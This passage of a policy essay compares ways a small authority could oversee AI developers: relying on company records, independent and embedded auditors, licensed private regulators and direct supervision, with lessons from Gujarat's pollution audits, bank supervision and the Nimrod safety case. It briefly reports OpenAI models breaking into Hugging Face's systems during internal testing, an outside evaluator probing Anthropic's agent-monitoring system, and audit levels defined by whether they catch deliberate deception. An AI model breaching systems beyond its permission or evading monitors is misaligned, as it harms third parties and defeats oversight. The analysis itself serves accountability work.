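| $1 million | $50,000 | Yes | Even certain detection would not deter |
| 1% of turnover ($100 million) | $5 million | Yes | More than 10% |
| 3% of turnover ($300 million) | $15 million | No | More than 3.3% |

The case for relying on records is strongest with the 3% fine, because the authority then has to catch only slightly more than one false record in thirty to make lying unprofitable. A small staff might manage that by checking files at random, provided the checks are good enough to expose a lie. If they expose only half of the lies, the authority must check more than one file in fifteen. If it usually imposes a tenth of the maximum fine, it must catch over a third of all false records. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of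 lying, so the real threshold could be lower than these figures.

### What happened when American states required plans

Some of the best evidence that planning duties change what firms do comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states began to require plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production and plan how to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under such laws with the rest, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the laws reduced their total releases of toxic chemicals by more and were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that these plants cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than comparable plants elsewhere.

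The comparison between states makes this fairly strong evidence, because a national trend such as cleaner machinery would have affected both groups. But the states chose whether to pass the laws, and those most worried about pollution may also have pressured factories in other ways.

The figures also come from the plants themselves, which report their releases to a federal database. A plant has to report a chemical only above a certain threshold, so a chemical that falls just below it disappears from the data as if the plant had stopped releasing it. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's progress report on research it funded, says this effect may account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Another study of pollution plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that closer monitoring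 could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. An AI authority would have similar trouble interpreting a fall in reported incidents.

How long such gains last is less clear. A firm probably makes its cheapest improvements first, so later plans would yield less. But some participants at a Harvard workshop summarised by Coglianese and Nash expected the effects to grow, because new information takes time to reach the people who design a firm's next product or production process. If they are right, the benefits could appear sooner in AI, because AI companies replace their models far more often than factories replace their production lines.

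Other schemes achieved less. Metal finishers that joined a voluntary EPA programme in 1998 reduced their pollution, but many of the improvements came before the programme began. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, firms that had adopted environmental management systems at their customers' insistence reported more progress than others on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

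The improvements in food safety were large, but the evidence that HACCP caused them is weaker. After HACCP took effect, Salmonella in American meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the decline. Department of Agriculture inspectors were also present in the meat plants throughout, and the department set limits on bacteria and tested for them. HACCP may well have helped, but it worked alongside direct supervision, so its results are weak evidence of what records can do alone.

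### Records as evidence for later rules

Ziosi and colleagues support California's law because they argue that disclosure gives legislators evidence for detailed rules later. This argument also supports Bailey's view of transparency as a starting point. Coglianese and Crum give an example of such a rule. Once a risk and its remedy are clear, a regulator can require the remedy, such as having a chatbot direct anyone who asks about methods of self-harm to a crisis line. The developer would still have to look for risks that no rule covers.

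Relying on providers' records works only if officials can compare them. American meat inspectors did not consistently identify repeat violations, partly because their department had no uniform criteria for them. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that the flexibility of the rules contributed, because when every firm has its own plan, every violation is different. Frontier developers also write their own safety frameworks, so an official reading five of them may struggle to tell which company is the most careful. A common template would make comparison easier, but it would remove some of the flexibility that justified the approach.

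### What the proponents ask for in return

The scholars who make this case do not think records are enough on their own. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions" when they produce plans. They want regulators or outside auditors to examine what firms do, and they want the rules to specify what information the auditors will receive.

In one of Coglianese and Crum's examples, a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 detected a woman crossing the road in the dark 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software could not classify her. They suggest that a regulator or outside auditor might have asked for more testing at night if one had reviewed the company's plan.

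Coglianese and Lazer say that when firms would rather not carry out their plans, officials must be able to see and evaluate the data behind a plan, have the technical skill to judge whether the plan fits the data, and be able to check that the firm follows it. To keep the data reliable, they suggest penalties for falsification, protection for whistleblowers, and independent measurement of some of the figures.

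American food regulators often failed to check whether firms' safety plans were sound. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the firm's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department's inspectors had been in the plants all along, but they could judge only whether a firm followed its plan. Officials at its two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans.

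Even a well-staffed authority would know less than the firms. The main reason to rely on firms is that they can find hazards an official would miss, but, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, those are also the hazards a firm can most easily leave out of its plan.

Another objection is that AI risks are harder to measure than pollution. Bennear could compare factories by the pounds of chemicals they released, but no comparable unit exists for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. Regulators in other industries face this problem too. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 report from the US National Academies, notes that regulation's effect on catastrophic risk can be hard to establish. It also says that regulators tend to combine management rules with more specific ones, and that they must consider how well they can audit and inspect before relying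 on flexible rules.

Coglianese and Crum see the difficulty of measurement as a reason to choose management-based regulation. They argue that when harms are hard to define, making firms define and search for them may be the only practical option. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers a numerical limit, because nobody yet knows what limit to set. But Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that rule one out also make it harder for officials to recognise good management. A frontier developer could follow a careful plan for years without anyone, including the developer, knowing whether the risk of a catastrophe had fallen.

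## The case for adding independent auditors

Supporters of independent auditing accept that companies know their own products best, but they want someone from outside to test a company's records before an authority relies on them. The auditor would use evidence that the public never sees, such as raw test data, unreleased versions of a model and interviews with staff. A small authority could then oversee the auditors instead of every provider.

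Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make this case in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because companies keep many safety details secret for good reason and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. For example, a developer that published a full account of its defences would help anyone who wanted to steal its model. It could instead show those defences to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could publish a conclusion. Companies already do this with accountants and the security testers they hire to break into their networks. Some of the paper's several dozen authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

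### How auditors could stretch a small staff

Suppose 200 companies sell hiring tools and the authority has enough staff for ten examinations a year. If it picks companies at random, each has a 5% chance of being examined. Now suppose eight audit firms review 25 companies each, and the authority uses its ten examinations to repeat audits, again chosen at random. Each company still has a 5% chance of being examined by officials. But if an audit firm routinely approves bad files, there is about a 75% chance that officials will repeat at least one of its audits. Officials can raise that to 100% by repeating at least one audit from every firm. The audit firm could lose its licence and all 25 clients, so it has more to lose from a single bad audit than the client does.

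This advantage depends on having many more providers than auditors. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and not many more organisations can audit them, so an authority would save little work by overseeing the auditors instead of the developers. For frontier developers, the better argument is that private auditors can recruit specialists and change their methods faster than a government can. Brundage and colleagues also make this argument.

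The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. Its staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these auditors were licensed professionals who knew they might be inspected. The PCAOB also employs several hundred people, so overseeing auditors well may take far more staff than the AI Office's safety unit has.

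### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from three weeks of outside testing to permanent access to a company's computers. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit so that readers of an audit report know how much to trust it. They also estimate costs, but describe those estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they would probably miss | Rough cost |
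|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Careless practice; selective use of favourable results | Hidden training runs; skilful or long-running deception | $1 million or more |
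| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

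They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year, and levels 3 and 4 no earlier than 2027. So the audits they recommend for now would catch mistakes and carelessness much more reliably than fraud.

For the hiring tool, that might be enough, since nobody at the company was lying. A level 1 auditor could send the tool pairs of applications that differ only in a career break, but would first have to think of testing for career breaks. A level 2 auditor who repeated the company's test from the raw data would probably notice that some applications had dropped out, and could ask the engineers why.

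Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, not only the products it sells. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during internal testing, which an audit limited to released products would not have covered. Audit findings go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that each report state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that the conclusions lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

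### Procedure or substance

Auditors can check a company's procedure, including whether it ran the tests it had promised to run and whether the right person approved the release. They can also check the substance of what it did, including whether those tests could have revealed the danger. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers how an outsider could assess whether a developer follows its own framework.

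Procedure takes less work to review, and two reviewers are more likely to agree about it. But a purely procedural review would have passed the hiring company, which ran its bias test, recorded the result and gave its reasons. The reviewer would have had to question the choice of test data to find the fault.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure outsiders. They also expect drawbacks, including leaks of sensitive information and damage to a company's reputation, and think companies can partly manage these by copying practices from other industries. For each choice, such as who conducts the review and how much the company publishes, they offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options. A company could therefore start with a minimalist review and expand it later, though it might never do so.

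The wording of a framework limits what either kind of reviewer can find. An auditor can hardly find a breach if a company promises only to "test for serious risks", but can check whether the company kept its word if the framework names the tests and the results that would stop a release. In their Carnegie report on California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

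The phrase "trust but verify" comes from an earlier report on frontier AI policy in California. Ziosi and colleagues see the approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in bad policies by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Auditors could make the evidence more reliable, since legislators who base later rules on false disclosures would be worse informed than they think. But SB 53 doesn't require audits. One of the report's writers works at Transluce, a non-profit that has since agreed to assess OpenAI.

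### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give outside bodies more power than auditors have. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government sets the required outcomes, each regulator designs its own rules and monitoring methods, and companies choose which regulator to hire. Officials check whether each regulator achieves the outcomes and withdraw its licence if it doesn't.

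A government might decide, for example, that equally qualified men and women must have nearly the same chance of passing a hiring tool's screening. One private regulator might test tools with pairs of matched applications, while another might monitor live results at employers. Officials could compare how the tools under each regulator treated applicants, so they would not need to know in advance which method was better.

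Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators that compete for clients to develop better and cheaper methods than a legislature could write into law. But competition could also make the regulators lenient, because many companies would prefer the one that gives them the least trouble. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes and removing lax regulators. Officials could measure outcomes for hiring tools, which produce results every day, but where the risk is a rare catastrophe, they might not learn that a private regulator was lax until after a disaster.

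California took a smaller step in this direction on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits covered by the law. Andrew Freedman leads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, he argues that qualified outsiders can keep pace with the technology, whereas a law would lock in a single test.

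OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A mostly procedural review could meet that definition.

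### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, though no law requires them to. An embedded assessor is an outsider with continuing access to a company's systems, documents and staff, much as an employee would have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic. The evaluator attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about.

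The second assessment was harder. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They lacked some of the evidence they needed because they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

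In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all of its safety information, because some would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

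The terms matter as much as the access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the main ones. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

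Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. A company could presumably withdraw such a commitment, though with some damage to its reputation.

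OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. "Confidential information" could cover a great deal in an AI company, so the value of these reports will depend on how narrowly OpenAI interprets the term.

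Charnock and colleagues recommend stricter terms than either company has announced in full. Evaluators should have the same access as an employee doing the same work, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every three months and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. If it failed to deal with a serious problem, the evaluators would take it to the board and, as a last resort, to the government. That would make embedded assessors more useful to a small authority, which would otherwise have to wait for a published report.

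### What METR found and could not publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's largest embedded assessment to date, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

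METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders could not have reached these conclusions with much confidence from the company's published safety framework. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

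According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

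For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. That scope is much broader than the categories it announced in October, perhaps because METR had started work two months earlier. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure what to make of it. Another expert might interpret it differently, and the public can't judge whose interpretation is better.

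A regulator could be better able than the public to evaluate an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If officials could read the full report, they could question the auditor's reasoning without releasing any secrets. They would need enough expertise to follow that reasoning, so part of the staffing problem would remain.

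### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether outside auditors tell the truth comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

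The researchers took 473 factories and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which made four changes:

- Factories no longer chose their auditors, whom the experiment assigned at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

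Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. An official who trusted the reports would have missed about 52 of every 59 offenders. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a measurement met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution and that their incentives had led them to report falsely.

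The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of American states with and without planning laws because assignment was random. The researchers also measured emissions themselves instead of relying on the factories' figures.

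The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes at once. An authority that copied only the random assignment might benefit much less.

### How AI auditing compares

AI auditors mostly work under a system closer to Gujarat's old one, in which companies chose their own auditors. In Illinois, large developers will choose their own auditors starting in 2028, subject to requirements on independence and expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded assessors. A register like California's can exclude unqualified auditors, but a company could still look for the most lenient one on it. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to discourage this, along with waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

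METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, so it had no fee to lose. But it needs access to do this work, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. Nothing suggests that this softened METR's conclusions, since it published both its disagreement about the threshold and the extent of the redactions. A less established evaluator might be more careful not to offend the company.

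Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study, yet they require payment from another source only at level 3, which they don't expect to be practical before 2027. That may be too late, judging by Gujarat, where the false reports came from simple, routine audits. In Illinois, the emergency management agency can already charge developers fees to cover its own costs, and a similar levy could fund auditors assigned by the state.

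Measurements are also rarely repeated. Illinois will receive the audit reports, but its law doesn't require officials to repeat a sample of the work. METR's redactions prevent outsiders from repeating much of its analysis. OpenAI's several assessors could help if two of them examined the same question separately, but each has its own agreed scope.

A more basic difference is that pollution is easier to measure. Two teams who measure the same chimney in the same week should get similar results, so a large gap suggests that one of them is careless or dishonest. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on one index of AI capabilities grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. If a second auditor had reported 1.3, officials could not have concluded that either was wrong, and could hardly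 have tied anyone's pay to accuracy. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Some claims about AI can be rechecked, much like a chimney reading. A second auditor can recount how many men and women passed a hiring tool's screening, or check whether a developer ran a promised test before release. The Gujarat reforms could work for these claims with few changes. They are less likely to work for a judgement that a model is safe, because even honest auditors may be mistaken.

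Auditors also need a regulator that acts on their reports. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, whereas the highest penalty in Illinois is $3 million, for a repeated violation. An honest report of a serious problem might still change a frontier developer's behaviour through bad publicity, but only if the public version describes the problem.

### California's AB 1

A new California bill would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026 and describes it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would strengthen SB 53 by placing state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model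 internally, as well as before releasing it.

The bill responds partly to the summer's incidents. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any of them, including the Hugging Face breach, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government, so much of what the public knows about them comes from voluntary disclosure. AB 1 would explicitly cover such incidents and require developers to report them within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to stop training or using a model, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An evaluator's warning could then lead to a shutdown order rather than a fine.

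State assignment would meet the first of the Gujarat conditions. Whether the evaluators would be as independent as Gujarat's auditors also depends on who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work. Legislators can still change the bill on all these points. Evaluators who stay at one company for years may also come to share its outlook, a risk that Gujarat's regular reassignment of auditors would have reduced.

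A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among safety work, research and serving customers, with independent verification. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, so auditors might be able to check these reports much as engineers rechecked the chimneys. The auditors would still have to agree which work counts as safety.

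The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of both bills, and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author of AB 1, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the text by Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He notes that it would also lower the law's size threshold for models from 10^26 training operations to 10^25, the figure the EU uses for systemic risk.

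The bill has only been introduced, and both houses of California's legislature and the governor would have to approve it. A bipartisan draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, would also override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced that draft, but Newsweek reports that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements if Congress passed it as written.

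## The case for direct supervision

Supporters of direct supervision want officials themselves to have continuous access and authority of the kind that California's AB 1 proposes. They argue that a company's records cover only what somebody there thought to write down. An auditor who checks those records against a standard will rarely find a danger that the standard doesn't mention.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills explains that officials with both information powers and discretion can look inside a company without first opening an investigation.

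### What the two powers add

Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more data. In the hiring example, it took an interview to explain why the bias test had missed the effect of career breaks. Supervisors who visit regularly also learn what is normal at a company, so they are more likely to notice a change.

Officials with discretion can fit their response to what they find. They might begin with informal advice, then require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills expects companies to cooperate more when openness leads to lighter oversight. He also thinks supervision is suitable while the worst risks are still speculative, because a government can build expertise and watch for warning signs before it writes detailed rules.

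Wills would give supervisors access to developers from the start, whereas the EU's AI Office usually has to begin with documents. Wills's proposed law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would report regularly on their safety measures and test results, and officials could follow up on anything that worried them. Officials would also learn about models that a company uses internally but has not announced.

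Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The hiring tool probably fails the first condition, because a numerical limit could work for it. Frontier developers meet that condition more easily. The third condition is the most doubtful for AI. An authority whose staff can't follow a developer's reasoning would not meet it, whatever its legal powers.

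### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, walk through the plant, watch the operators and look into faults as they occur. Specialists from regional offices visit for more detailed inspections. Resident inspectors stay at a plant for at most seven years, so they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

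Larger banks get larger supervisory teams. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest banking groups. Such teams receive reports from the bank as often as daily, meet its managers from the board down, and choose subjects for closer examination. Some American examiners work permanently in a bank's offices, while British regulators mostly don't, since a bank examiner can do nearly everything remotely. AI supervisors could probably work remotely too, except when they needed to study a model's weights without creating another copy that could be stolen.

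Direct supervision, sometimes called dedicated continuous supervision, is expensive. It makes sense only where a failure could do enormous damage and there are few companies to watch, and frontier AI arguably meets both conditions. Assigning a team of 15 to 20 people to each of five developers would require 75 to 100 people, two to three times as many as the AI Office's 36-person unit.

Companies find permanent teams of supervisors harder to outwit than a fixed reporting form. Daniel Tarullo gives an example in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). Under early international rules, banks had to hold capital (a cushion against losses) for credit lines of more than a year but not for shorter ones. Many banks then offered credit lines that lasted just under a year, obeying the rule while taking more risk than regulators had intended. The public could not see this, but two supervisors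 at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed it and wrote about it. A developer could similarly train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations and stay outside California's SB 53.

Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, thinks banking rules will always have this weakness, because nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly. Regulators instead measure substitutes such as capital, and supervisors look for banks that meet the requirements but defeat their purpose. AI laws rely on weaker substitutes. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is, and a published safety framework is an even rougher guide to how careful the developer is.

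### How compliance becomes symbolic

A company can comply only on paper without intending to deceive anyone. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, explained how in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors usually can't observe the quality of a hospital's care or a university's teaching, so they examine the system that managers use to control quality. Managers respond by building systems that are easy to audit, with written targets and signatures at each stage. Auditors confirm that the system exists, and people are reassured. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". Governments often order more audits after a scandal shows that earlier ones failed.

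Power interpreted what he saw in British companies and public services rather than measuring how often audits fail. The Gujarat experiment did measure audit failure, but of a different kind, in which auditors reported false readings. It also suggests that a ritual audit can become a real one if somebody repeats the auditors' work and changes who pays them.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts treat such structures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify in detail what employers had to do. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures, which personnel managers, and over time judges, came to regard as compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly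 treated the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Judges did this most when the worker had little power and when they had no direct evidence of how the employer behaved.

The sample covers only disputes that ended in a written opinion, and some of the policies may well have reduced discrimination. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined which ones did, using three decades of data on 708 American workplaces. Diversity training did little to raise the share of women and Black people in management. Employers made more progress when they made particular people responsible for raising it. An AI regulator could learn from both results, since officials could easily start to treat a well-written framework under SB 53 as evidence of safety.

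The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws are vague, so compliance staff and software vendors turn them into forms. Engineers fill in the forms, often with little effect on the product, and the company presents them as proof that it obeyed the law. Waldman relied on interviews with people in the industry and on vendors' material, which are better evidence of how the process works than of how common it is.

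Facebook is an example of the risk. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively since February 2015. During those two years, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data without their consent.

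Edelman's and Waldman's work suggests some ways to tell whether an AI provider's compliance is real.

| What the provider has | Sign that it is symbolic | Sign that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| An audit report | The auditor confirmed that a testing procedure existed | The auditor repeated a test and published the result |
| A risk assessment | Staff wrote it after they had settled the design | The design changed because of it, or the release came later |
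| A complaints procedure | Nobody can name anything that a complaint changed | Complaints led to repairs, and the problem became rarer |
| A head of safety | The post is advisory, or stands empty | The holder can stop a release and has done so |

A file that a provider prepares for a regulator would show few of the signs of real compliance. To find the rest, an official would usually have to compare drafts with release dates, read meeting minutes or ask the head of safety when she last refused to approve something. This is a strong argument for giving the regulator a right to question staff, even if it rarely has time to do so.

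### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot air pipe. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a file meant to identify every hazard that could destroy the aircraft and show that each was under control. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

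BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

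The file did include the fatal hazard, as H73. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. The Review found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE managers gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led that team, told the inquest that his team had made mistakes in the assessment, Army Technology reported. He also said that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

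Several people could have caught the error. The ministry had given the project to a fairly junior employee, and its team did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that officials approved the file during a PowerPoint session. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had not helped to write the file, and few of them knew it existed.

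Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete. In November 2004, while the work was under way, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, but this did not change their minds. They were also short of money and time. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of part of the Review kept by a veterans' association, describes shrinking resources and growing operational and financial pressure from 1998 to 2006.

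The companies did not accept everything in the Review. BAE Systems said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report.

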